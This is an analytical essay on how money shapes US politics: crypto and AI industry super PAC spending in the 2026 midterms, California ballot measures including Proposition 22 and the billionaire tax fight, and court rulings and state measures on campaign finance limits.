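Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026 and took a softer line on crypto. The industry attacked him anyway, according to the Washington Examiner's *Crypto PACs still targeting Sherrod Brown even after he softened criticism*. It spent about $64 million on the race, $40 million supporting the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and $24 million opposing Brown. Brown won decisively. The industry spent about 60% more than in 2024 and got the opposite result, which suggests that the national mood mattered more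 than its money in both elections. The money may still have reduced Brown's margin.

Fairshake also lost an ally in Wisconsin when voters unseated Bryan Steil, chairman of the House subcommittee on digital assets. Its only win in a competitive general election was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent who had himself spoken well of crypto. That spending helped protect Pete Ricketts, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee.

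The industry did better in primaries. White counts $48.5 million of crypto spending in competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million backed winners. One winner, Christian Menefee in Houston, defeated Al Green, a crypto critic on the House Financial Services Committee. Crypto groups had spent millions on that race, but Green had already lost his old seat to redistricting, and Duong says many observers thought from the start that Menefee would very likely win.

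Fairshake said it was proud to have helped Ricketts, and that members of the new Congress could "protect consumers and American jobs or fight progress". But Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, report that crypto lobbyists were asking whether the industry had backed the right candidates, and quote the financial analyst Jaret Seiberg saying the results were "souring the political environment for crypto". Before the results, Ripple's chief legal officer said the industry's position was still far better than it had been two years earlier, which is hard to dispute as far as the law is concerned.

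### The AI industry copies the method

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, launched in August 2025 with much the same design as Fairshake. It supports light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. It has an affiliate for each party, American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats, and shares a major donor with Fairshake. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. By April 2026, the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026).

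A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards on AI and also has an arm for each party. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from the AI company Anthropic, according to a news story posted by Rep. Lieu's office. The nonprofit does not name its donors, so the source of most of the rest is unknown. Anthropic disclosed its gift and barred the group from using it on elections. That restriction may have had little effect, since money for public education lets a group spend more of its other money on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network.

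*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Estimates of the spending in support of Bores range from about $13 million to $19 million, probably because some include groups outside Public First, such as one funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen.

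The attack advertisements against Bores avoided the subject of AI, just as the crypto PACs' advertisements had avoided crypto. They linked him to Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which was more likely to turn Manhattan Democrats against him than his views on AI were.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Leading the Future defeated its target but did little to advance its policy, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also wanted a moratorium on new data centres. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that, on election night, Lasher told both groups of AI donors he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

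Nobody claimed much of a victory. Leading the Future said only that it would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash had lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, according to a news story reposted by Encode AI.

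Calvin's account is plausible but impossible to check. Bores's rise also coincided with a campaign supporting him that cost more than the attacks on him. Lasher was already expected to win and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg. Because every side had money behind it, the result is weak evidence of what any of the spending achieved.

Leading the Future had more success elsewhere. It claimed early primary victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, according to Fox News. It did better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). Many of the candidates it backed were probably favourites, as Fairshake's were.

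### AI money in the general election

After New York, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by then and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular AI was. But the networks' strategy had included spending on safe seats from the beginning, so fear of voters may not be the whole explanation.

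The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future supported the Republican, Darline Graham. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million, and White puts AI spending on the race at almost $4.1 million. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname may have helped, but the margin moved towards the Democrats less in South Carolina than in Texas, so there is no sign of an unusually large backlash.

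Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, so it is hard to fully accept Public First's claim that the results were "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". One of its successes was in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel. But Democrats were winning such seats across the country. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

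Polls show that AI is unpopular. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, 57% of voters thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI had grown in importance to voters more than any other issue, but still ranked only 29th of 39. Neither result shows how voters respond when they learn that an AI company's executives are paying for a campaign.

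AI is nonetheless a much more visible issue than crypto was in 2024. Under Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, that visibility should make the industry's money less effective. Leading the Future's donors may also have less to fight for than they did at the start. According to the story that Encode AI reposted, OpenAI has begun to support stricter state safety rules and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models.

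### Whether a threat survives a defeat

When a donor carries out a threat, everyone can see how much damage it does, unlike with the unexecuted threats in Chamon and Kaplan's theory. Events in Ohio made Fairshake look more dangerous in 2024 than it probably was, and weaker in 2026. White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to fear it.

The threat of super PAC spending may still have some influence on legislators. Suppose a senator has a 60% chance of re-election and used to believe that an attack by Fairshake would cut it to 45%. After Brown's victory, she thinks an attack would cut it only to 55%. Avoiding that five-point drop is still a good reason to give the industry what it wants on a technical bill that her voters will never hear about. If her voters do care about the bill, she may lose more by giving in.

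The Clarity Act vote, which came before the defeat in Ohio, fits this reasoning. Fairshake had started the year with $193 million, and nine Senate Democrats were up for re-election in November. All nine voted against the industry, including Cory Booker and Mark Warner, whom it considered allies. By then the bill had become a fight about Trump's businesses, which Democratic voters cared about far more than rules for crypto tokens.

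Fairshake's choice of targets may have weakened the threat further. Legislators have a reason to give in only if doing so protects them, and Brown's softer line on crypto had not protected him. Booker and Warner had opposed the Clarity Act, but they held fairly safe seats, and industry executives told Lang that attacking them could backfire. Supporting the industry did not guarantee help either. Fairshake spent nothing on the primary that Dan Goldman, a New York Democrat who had voted for the Clarity Act, lost to the crypto critic Brad Lander.

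Attacking Democrats also gave them a reason to retaliate. From January, they will control the committees that write crypto law, and they plan to investigate crypto companies with ties to Trump. Before the election, one executive told Lang that attacking Democrats "didn't do us a lot of good".

The threat is probably strongest in primaries. A House member in a safe seat has little to fear from a general election, so Brown's victory in Ohio should not reassure her much. Crypto groups spent about $170 million of the roughly $260 million they had, which would leave some $90 million for the next round. But primary attacks can also fail, as in Illinois, where Juliana Stratton won the Democratic Senate nomination despite about $10 million of crypto spending against her. She will take her seat in January.

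## Ballot measures as a way for money to write law

In roughly half of US states, a sponsor can write a law and put it directly to voters as a ballot initiative. A super PAC, by contrast, can help elect legislators but cannot make them vote its way.

### Getting on the ballot

In California, the sponsor of a ballot measure writes the text, pays a $2,000 filing fee and receives an official title and summary from the attorney general. The sponsor may also pay lawyers to draft the text, but gathering signatures usually costs far more. An ordinary law needs signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and a constitutional amendment needs 8%. For the 2026 ballot, 8% meant 874,641 signatures, according to Pillsbury's *Billion-Dollar Question*.

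Sponsors of ballot measures have only a few months to collect signatures, so nearly all hire professional firms (de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser, *Financing Direct Democracy*, 2010). A successful petition drive in California cost an average of $2.9 million in 2016, or $6.20 per required signature (Ballotpedia, *Ballot measure signature costs, 2026*). At that price, qualifying a constitutional amendment would now cost about $5.4 million. The real figure is probably much higher, because signature costs nearly doubled between 2020 and 2022 (Marketplace, *The cost of getting citizen-led initiatives on the ballot has nearly doubled*, 2022).

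A large company can easily afford to get a measure on the ballot, but most citizens' groups cannot. New America's *The Economics of Direct Democracy* concludes that money matters most at this stage and does not reliably decide the vote that follows.

Once an initiative is on the ballot, legislators cannot amend it and the governor cannot veto it. After it passes, California's legislature cannot change it unless the measure allows changes or voters approve them, so the sponsor's wording can last longer than that of an ordinary law.

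An initiative can also change the law without a vote, because sponsors may withdraw it in exchange for concessions. In June 2026, last-minute agreements removed several proposals from California's ballot, according to *The Friday Wrap-Up* from Orange County's Office of Legislative Affairs. The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber surveyed 156 interest groups that had been active in ballot campaigns. Many said they backed measures less to make policy directly than to send a signal to legislators, draw attention to an issue or satisfy their own members. Studies of election results miss any influence of this kind.

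### Whether spending changes the vote

Early research found that spending against a measure tended to defeat it, while spending in favour did little. Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999) similarly concluded that companies and trade associations could often block a proposal they disliked but had trouble passing one that mainly benefited them. Spending by citizens' groups seemed to do more to help a measure pass.

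De Figueiredo and colleagues got the traditional result when they simply compared spending with outcomes for 329 California ballot measures from 1976 to 2004. An extra $1 million spent against a measure lowered its chance of passing by about 4 percentage points, while spending in favour made no clear difference.

They argued that selection had produced this pattern. Donors to candidates often back likely winners, who can return the favour in office. Sponsors of a ballot measure have no such reason to spend more on a sure win, so they spend most when they might lose. Early polls on 34 initiatives supported this explanation. Supporters spent about $250,000 more for each percentage point closer the polls were to an even split. They also spent an extra $15.6 million on measures that benefited only one to three industries, which tend to start out unpopular. Expensive campaigns therefore often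 fail because they were hard to win from the start, which makes the spending look ineffective.

To correct for this, de Figueiredo and colleagues looked only at the 137 measures that reached the ballot by petition. They predicted each side's spending from how much particular industries stood to gain or lose. Industries with a lot at stake raise more money but cannot vote, so the researchers assumed that these stakes affected the result only through spending. At average spending levels, an extra $100,000 in 1982–84 dollars (roughly $350,000 today) spent in favour of a measure raised its chance of passing by about 1.4 percentage points, and the same amount spent against it lowered that chance by about 1.9 points. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

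The assumption is questionable because voters may dislike a measure for enriching one industry. But that would make supporters' money look less effective than it is, so it would not explain why the researchers found an effect. The inconsistent results are a bigger concern. The researchers found no clear effect of either side's money in presidential election years. When they measured vote share instead of passage, they found an effect of supporters' money only after excluding lopsided contests.

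In *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?*, Stratmann (2006) compared television advertising and county votes on the same measures across five California media markets between 2000 and 2004. He found that advertising on both sides affected the vote. But the study covered only 18 initiatives, and campaigns may advertise most where a measure already appeals to voters.

A preliminary paper by Aspuru and Navarro (2023), *Ballot measures, political advertising and contribution caps*, uses counties near state borders to help separate the effect of advertising from voters' existing opinions. Four California counties, for example, get their television from Reno, Nevada. Campaigns buy few advertisements there because most viewers can't vote in California, so voters in these counties see fewer than their neighbours for reasons largely unrelated to their opinions. Across 50 heavily advertised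 measures from 2010 to 2020, showing 1,000 more advertisements than the other side was associated with a gain of about 0.8 to 1.1 points in the margin. In the border counties, advertisements against a measure appeared about twice as effective as those in favour, though this difference could be due to chance.

These studies are consistent with Kalla and Broockman's experiments, in which campaign contact had a clearer effect on ballot measures than on general elections for office. Money can help pass a measure as well as defeat one.

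The "no" side still has an advantage, because initiatives tend to lose support during the campaign. The winning initiatives in de Figueiredo and colleagues' data started with an average of 57% support among decided voters, and only 43% of all the initiatives passed. A voter who doesn't understand a proposal can keep things as they are by voting no. Opponents need to find only one provision that worries people, and the sponsor can't rewrite it during the campaign. Even if a dollar has the same effect on either side, defending an existing law usually takes less money than passing a new one.

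### Proposition 22

Companies can nevertheless pass a law they wrote for themselves. In 2019 California adopted a law that threatened to make drivers for ride-hailing and delivery apps employees, which would have raised the companies' costs. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies responded with Proposition 22, which kept the drivers as independent contractors and gave them more limited benefits than employees receive, such as minimum earnings and help with health insurance. The companies spent about $200 million, roughly ten times as much as their opponents, and 59% of voters approved the measure in November 2020.

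Proposition 22 also required a seven-eighths majority in each house of the legislature for most amendments. A trial judge struck the measure down in 2021, but an appeals court restored most of it in 2023 and the California Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. However, the appeals court removed language that would have made it very hard for legislators to let drivers bargain collectively, and in 2025 the legislature gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise. The companies kept the main provision they had paid for but did not gain complete control over how the state regulates them.

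### California's billionaire tax

In 2026 a health care workers' union, SEIU-UHW, used the same process to seek a tax on some of the richest people in the world. Its measure, Proposition 40, would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of people with more than $1 billion who lived in California on 1 January 2026. Between 200 and 250 people would have had to pay. It would have excluded real estate, pensions and most retirement accounts, and 90% of the revenue would have gone to health care, where the state faced large cuts in federal funding.

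Technology billionaires responded by putting two measures of their own on the ballot. The main committee behind the measures, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million. Google co-founder Sergey Brin set it up and gave it $102 million.

| Measure | Main provision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 40 | One-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth | Failed, 47.2% to 52.8% |
| Proposition 41 | No new state taxes exempt from the state's spending limit; audits of programmes that new special taxes fund | Failed |
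| Proposition 42 | No new state taxes on financial assets or other personal property; limits on retroactive taxes | Passed with about 51.3% |

If voters approve two conflicting measures on the same day, the one with more "yes" votes prevails. Both rival measures were written to conflict with the tax, Proposition 40, which applied to financial assets and exempted its revenue from the state's spending limit. Proposition 41 would have prohibited that exemption, and Proposition 42 would have prohibited taxing financial assets. If 10 million people had voted on each measure, with 5.1 million approving Proposition 40 and 5.2 million approving Proposition 42, courts could have declared the tax void even though a majority had voted for it.

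Opponents could therefore win either by defeating the tax or by passing a more popular rival measure. Proposition 40 would have needed more than 51.3% to beat Proposition 42. If about the same number of people voted on both measures, the union was about 4 points short rather than 3.

According to Kiernan (2026), in *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes*, the rival measures also forced the union to spend most of its available money on gathering signatures, which left it little for answering attacks. They gave opponents something to support as well. The campaign for Proposition 42 presented it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts, though the billionaire tax would have reached retirement savings only in a few types of account worth more than $10 million. Voters' usual caution may even have helped Proposition 42, because a "yes" vote kept financial assets untaxed.

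### Whether the money decided the result

Wealthy opponents spent $378.4 million against the tax and on the rival measures, while the tax's supporters raised $33.5 million (Hong 2026, *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*). The opponents' total includes the money billionaires put behind Proposition 42, estimated at $159 million (Yu, Hwang and Kuang 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*).

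Both results were close enough for money to have decided them. Proposition 40 would have tied if 2.8% of voters had switched sides, and Proposition 42 if only 1.3% had. In Aspuru and Navarro's data, a large advertising advantage of one standard deviation was associated with a change of 2.1 to 2.5 points in the margin. That is almost all of Proposition 42's 2.6-point lead, but less than half of Proposition 40's 5.6-point loss. An advantage of more than ten to one could have had a larger effect, although returns probably fall at such high spending. In de Figueiredo and colleagues' data, only 2% of initiative campaigns spent at least $20 million in 1982–84 dollars, or about $70 million today.

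The tax also had opponents whom the billionaires did not need to pay. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed it early, tried to keep it off the ballot and later endorsed Proposition 42 (Hwang 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Planned Parenthood, the California Teachers Association and the California Medical Association also opposed the tax. Critics warned that rich taxpayers would leave a state that depends heavily on their income tax. The California Democratic Party supported the tax, so Democratic voters heard conflicting advice from leaders they trusted. That could easily have swayed 3% of the electorate, and advertising could have spread the governor's objections further.

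General dislike of taxes is a weaker explanation. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, places the result in a long history of Californians voting against higher taxes. But the same voters approved a tax on high incomes, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026). Measures that redistribute wealth have been the most popular kind of state initiative over the past 15 years, according to the Center for Work and Democracy's *Ballot Initiatives*. One might have expected a tax on about 250 billionaires to do better, which is some evidence that the campaign against it worked.

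Most voters under 30 supported the tax, while about 7 in 10 of those aged 65 and over opposed it, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). This split is consistent with warnings about retirement savings having swayed voters, since they should have worked best on older people, but older people may also have been more sceptical of the tax from the start.

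Proposition 41 had the same donors and still failed, which shows that money was not enough by itself. It dealt with spending limits and audits, which are harder to win votes for than protection for retirement savings, and its backers may also have spent less on it.

The clearest effect of the money from a few billionaires was to get a constitutional ban on new wealth taxes onto the ballot, where it probably would not have appeared otherwise. The tax might have lost even without their money, given the governor's opposition.

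### What the tax would have cost

The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst predicted tens of billions, and the Hoover Institution's *Prop 40*, which criticized the tax, estimated about $40 billion before counting lost income tax. Even by the $40 billion estimate, opponents spent less than 1% of what they stood to lose, so the campaign would have paid for itself on average if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by one percentage point.

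The stakes were also large enough to overcome free-riding. If the measure had raised $40 billion, the average billionaire would have owed $160 million to $200 million. Someone worth $250 billion would have owed $12.5 billion, so contributing $102 million would have been worthwhile if it raised the chance of defeating the measure by about 0.8 percentage points, even if nobody else gave anything. The revenue would have come to only about $1,000 for each of California's 39 million residents, which may help explain why supporters raised so much less.

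The true savings may be smaller because the state might never have collected the whole tax. Brin and his Google co-founder, Larry Page, were among at least six billionaires who publicly left California before the tax's residency date, though the state could have disputed whether they had really moved. Opponents would also have challenged the tax in federal court, partly on the grounds that it covered assets outside California. But these figures leave out the value of making future wealth taxes harder to pass.

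### What courts and voters can still undo

Voters can repeal Proposition 42 by a simple majority, either through another initiative or through an amendment that two-thirds of both houses of the legislature agree to put on the ballot. One supporter nonetheless said that it "permanently protects" savings from new taxes, according to *Sergey Brin's $102 million helped sink California's billionaire tax* (Wallace, 2026). The measure has no effect on federal taxes, and Newsom says he supports a national minimum tax on billionaires.

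The ban restricts legislators more than it restricts the union. Legislators who want a differently designed wealth tax must now amend the constitution before they can pass one. Proposition 40 was already a constitutional amendment, so a new version would face the same 8% signature requirement. It would also have to override Proposition 42, which would let opponents say that it removes protection from ordinary people's savings.

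Courts will have to decide how broadly the ban applies. It does not affect existing income taxes, but critics say it could block new taxes on capital gains, the profits people make from selling assets. A court could also strike down part of the measure, though Proposition 22's main provision survived more than three years of legal challenges.

SEIU-UHW plans to put a billionaire tax on the ballot again in 2028 if the legislature does not find another way to fund health care. The tax's opponents would then have to decide whether to pay for another campaign on this scale.

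## Campaigns to change the rules on political money

Proposition 42 protects wealth from one kind of tax in one state. A change in campaign finance law has wider effects, because it changes how every later attempt at influence can be funded, whatever the subject. Suppose a political committee wants to spend $1 million on advertisements attacking a senator. Until 2010 it could accept no more than $5,000 a year from each person, so it needed at least 200 donors. Now one person can pay for all the advertisements, though they may be no more persuasive than before.

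Lawsuits to loosen the rules cost far less than election campaigns, and political parties and advocacy groups have brought most of the important ones. Both facts should ease what would otherwise be a serious free-riding problem, since a donor who pays to loosen a rule wins the same right for his opponents.

### How the courts removed the limits

Congress set most of the modern limits in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. Federal courts have since struck down many of them under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

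| Ruling | What it made lawful | Who sued | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) | Unlimited spending by candidates, and by people acting independently of them | Politicians, small parties, civil liberties groups and a rich donor | 7–1 on independent spending |
| *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) | Unlimited independent spending by corporations and unions | A conservative nonprofit | 5–4 |
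| *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* (2010, appeals court) | Unlimited gifts to groups that only spend independently | A new political group | 9–0 |
| *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) | Giving the maximum to any number of candidates and committees | A businessman and the Republican National Committee | 5–4 |
| *FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022) | Using donations made after an election to repay any amount a candidate lent the campaign | A senator and his campaign | 6–3 |
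| *NRSC v. FEC* (2026) | Unlimited party spending in coordination with candidates | Two Republican committees and two politicians | 6–3 |

In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court reasoned that reaching a mass audience costs money, so a limit on spending is a limit on speech. Only the need to prevent corruption, or the appearance of it, could justify such a limit. The justices thought that independent spending was less useful to a candidate and less likely to be part of a bargain, so they struck down limits on it. They upheld limits on contributions because those limits restrict speech less and because contributions can buy favours more directly. One plaintiff was Stewart Mott, a General Motors heir who had given more than $200,000 to Eugene McCarthy's 1968 presidential campaign. After the ruling he still could not give a candidate that much, but he could spend as much as he liked on his own advertisements.

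Citizens United, a nonprofit, wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. The law barred corporations, including nonprofits, from paying for broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election. Five justices decided that independent spending, including by corporations, does not corrupt. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that "ingratiation and access, in any event, are not corruption". If money mainly buys access, as much of the evidence suggests, the government may not cite money's main effect as a reason to limit independent spending.

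Two months later, in *SpeechNow*, an appeals court in Washington reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a gift to a group that only spends independently. SpeechNow's lawyers came from two nonprofits, the Institute for Justice, which had started with seed money from the industrialist Charles Koch, and what is now the Institute for Free Speech, founded by former FEC chairman Bradley Smith. The Obama administration did not appeal, so the Supreme Court has never ruled directly on super PACs.

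Shaun McCutcheon, an Alabama businessman, objected to a $123,200 cap on one person's total gifts to federal candidates, parties and PACs over two years. The cap let a donor give the full $5,200 to nine candidates but not to a tenth. Chief Justice John Roberts found it hard to see why the tenth would be corruptible if the first nine were not. The government feared that donors would get around the limit on gifts to a candidate by sending money through other committees. Roberts answered that disclosure and earmarking rules, which count a gift routed through a party as a gift to the candidate, already addressed that risk.

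Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, created his own test case by lending his campaign $260,000 the day before the 2018 election, $10,000 more than it could legally repay from donations made after the vote. The dissenting justices saw an obvious danger because money that repays a winner's loan goes to the winner personally. The majority found no proof of corruption and thought the cap discouraged candidates from lending to their campaigns.

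In 2011 the Court also struck down an Arizona scheme that sought to offset private money by giving more public money to candidates with less funding (Martin and Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending*).

### NRSC v. FEC

A cap used to limit how much a party could spend on advertising it planned and bought with its candidate. The cap ranged from $65,300 to about $32.4 million, depending on the office and the state, according to Ballotpedia. Any spending above the cap had to be independent of the candidate. In 2021–22, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) spent about $15.5 million in coordination with candidates, and its House counterpart spent about $8.3 million, according to Oyez, a legal archive.

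The two committees sued in November 2022 with JD Vance, then a Senate candidate, and Representative Steve Chabot. They had to overcome a 2001 precedent, *Colorado II*, that had upheld the caps partly because large gifts could give donors "undue influence" over officeholders. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that later cases, including *McCutcheon* and *Cruz*, had rejected this reason, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The government may now act only against quid pro quo corruption (money given in exchange for an official act) or its appearance.

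*Colorado II* had also relied on the danger that donors would use parties to get round the limits on gifts to candidates. Kavanaugh answered, much as Roberts had in 2014, that those limits, the earmarking rules and disclosure were together enough protection. Each ruling thus relied on the rules that were still in force. A successful challenge to the limits on gifts to candidates would remove one of the protections that made the party caps seem unnecessary.

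In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a party could now serve as "an alternative checking account for a campaign", according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court sides with GOP, loosens campaign spending rules*. She estimated that a donor could give a party up to half a million dollars to cover a candidate's bills, compared with $7,000 given directly, and the candidate could ask for the gift. But the ruling did not change the limits on gifts to parties, as Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination between Political Parties* points out. Rick Hasen, an election law scholar, thought the ruling might improve matters if parties are more responsible than super PACs. He has a point, since the same donor could already give a super PAC $50 million, although a super PAC cannot pay the candidate's bills.

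The parties also gained cheaper advertising, because campaigns are entitled to lower television and radio rates than outside groups. Suppose a slot costs a campaign $600 and an outside group $1,000. A party that moves $60 million into coordinated advertising gets 100,000 slots instead of 60,000, and the extra 40,000 would have cost it $40 million at the outside rate. If the lawsuit cost $5 million, the party would gain advertising worth eight times that amount in one election.

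Both parties get the same discount, so the one with more money benefits more. The NRSC told campaigns in a memo, quoted in Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits*, that "the more a committee raises, the more it benefits". At the end of May the main Republican committees had $256 million, while the Democratic ones had $127 million and owed $18 million, but the Democrats still won both chambers five months later.

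Congress has loosened the rules too. In December 2014 a provision near the end of a 1,600-page spending bill created the special party accounts, which let one person give a national party ten times as much as before. Leaders of both parties wanted the money, and probably few voters noticed. Donors can also give a party extra money specifically for legal work, which can include suing to remove the remaining limits.

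### What the funders achieved

The public record does not show what these lawsuits cost. Parties report payments to lawyers but not always which case they were for, and nonprofit law firms do not have to name their donors. In 2001 a Republican committee made much the same argument against the party caps as the NRSC made in 2026, and lost by 5 to 4. All five justices in that majority had left the Court by the second case. The challengers had money both times, so the change of justices explains the different result much better than the funding does.

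*Citizens United* has a similar history. In 2003 the Court upheld the broadcast rule by 5 to 4, but Samuel Alito then replaced Sandra Day O'Connor, who had voted with the majority. The nonprofit's case raised only fairly narrow questions about the film by the time it reached the justices. The justices themselves asked for a second hearing on whether corporations could be barred from election spending at all.

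Super PACs would probably have appeared without SpeechNow's backers. One appeals court had already struck down a limit on gifts to independent groups in 2008, and several others did so in the three years after *SpeechNow*. Bill Clinton had appointed three of the nine judges who decided *SpeechNow*. The group's backers did not have to win over a reluctant court, but they got the ruling somewhat sooner and perhaps sped up its application nationwide.

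Elections also changed which side the government took. In 2024 the FEC defended the party caps in the appeals court. The judges upheld the caps because they had to follow *Colorado II*, although several suggested that the Supreme Court should reconsider that ruling. After Donald Trump returned to office, with Vance as vice-president, the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to strike the caps down. The justices had to appoint an outside lawyer to defend them, and Democratic committees also joined the case to defend them.

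Money still mattered, because courts can rule only on cases that somebody brings, and experienced lawyers can pick sympathetic plaintiffs and bring the easier cases first. Kavanaugh used *McCutcheon* and *Cruz* as precedents against the party caps. The FEC's *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al v. Federal Election Commission et al* lists at least 15 outside briefs for the challengers at the main stage of the case, including briefs from the US Chamber of Commerce and the Cato Institute, and eight for the limits. According to the NRSC, Noel Francisco, the government's chief Supreme Court lawyer in Trump's first term, argued for the Republicans. But six justices already held a narrow view of corruption, so they probably needed little persuading.

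Lawyers bring the cases they expect to win, much as Fairshake backs favourites, so a long run of victories is little evidence of what the spending added. Donors may have had more influence over who became a judge. The Judicial Crisis Network, a conservative nonprofit that does not name its donors, said it would spend $10 million to support Neil Gorsuch's 2017 nomination to the Supreme Court. But Republicans controlled the Senate and would probably have confirmed him without the advertisements.

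### Maine's limit on gifts to super PACs

Reformers have also used test cases. In November 2024, 74.9% of Maine's voters approved a limit of $5,000 a year on gifts to any PAC for independent spending on state and local candidates. Testimony on an earlier version, published by the Maine Legislature, described a single-donor super PAC that spent about $300,000 on a district attorney primary, four times what both candidates had raised together.

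Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who founded the reform group Equal Citizens, chose Maine because the region's federal appeals court, the First Circuit, had never ruled on super PACs, according to Bangor Daily News (2025). If that court upheld the limit, it would contradict the other appeals courts, and the Supreme Court would find it hard to avoid the question. The Maine Policy Institute, a free-market think tank, has described this as Lessig's goal.

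Two Maine PACs sued in December 2024, and a federal magistrate judge struck down the limit the following July. The ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* (2025), answers three arguments for the limit:

- **Bribery.** Maine argued that a politician could sell official acts for gifts to a friendly super PAC, and cited two criminal cases that involved such allegations. The judge accepted for the sake of argument that this could happen. But *Citizens United* had treated the risk from independent spending as too small to justify a limit, and a gift to the group that does the spending is a step further from the candidate.
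- **Appearances.** Supporters of the limit pointed to the vote and to a survey in which most people expected corruption from gifts above $5,000. The judge replied that similar concerns had not saved the limits in *Citizens United*.
- **Dependence.** Supporters also argued that the First Amendment, as its authors understood it, lets governments stop politicians from becoming dependent on donors instead of voters. The judge was bound by Supreme Court decisions that recognise only quid pro quo corruption.

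In *If not now, when?*, Lessig (2026) criticizes the reasoning that led from *Citizens United* to *SpeechNow*. The ban on coordinating with candidates applies to a super PAC but not to its donors. A donor can promise a governor $1 million for her super PAC in return for a veto, and the super PAC can then spend the money without speaking to her.

This is a good objection to the claim that such gifts cannot corrupt. But Lessig goes too far when he writes that the judge acknowledged that they do corrupt, since she only assumed it. It is also unclear how much the limit would achieve, because the explicit deal in the example is already a crime and a billionaire could still spend $1 million on his own advertisements.

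The First Circuit heard the appeal on 29 July 2026 (Miller, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*, 2026), and the case is still pending. Equal Citizens' *Opening Brief* (2025) emphasizes the argument from original meaning, which seems designed to appeal to conservative justices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed briefs against the limit in both courts, according to its *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* (2025).

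### Montana's Initiative 194

Voters in four states decided campaign finance measures in November 2026, according to TriplePundit. Montana's measure, Initiative 194, went the furthest. It passed by 65% to 34% and will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it.

The initiative redefines the legal powers of "artificial persons", which include companies, trade associations, unions and nonprofits. They keep the powers "necessary or convenient" for their purposes, but these no longer include spending money to influence a candidate's election or a ballot measure. The rule applies to any organisation that does business or owns property in the state, including those based elsewhere. *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that individuals, PACs and news coverage are exempt.

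An organisation that breaks the rule loses the privileges Montana gives it, including limited liability, which protects owners from having to pay a company's debts. A large company could treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but it could hardly operate without limited liability.

Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, devised the legal theory. Courts have long described corporations as creations of state law, and states have reserved the authority to change corporate powers. Moore argues that *Citizens United* protects a corporation's right to use its power to spend on politics, but that no case requires a state to grant that power. He therefore calls the approach "redefinition" rather than regulation.

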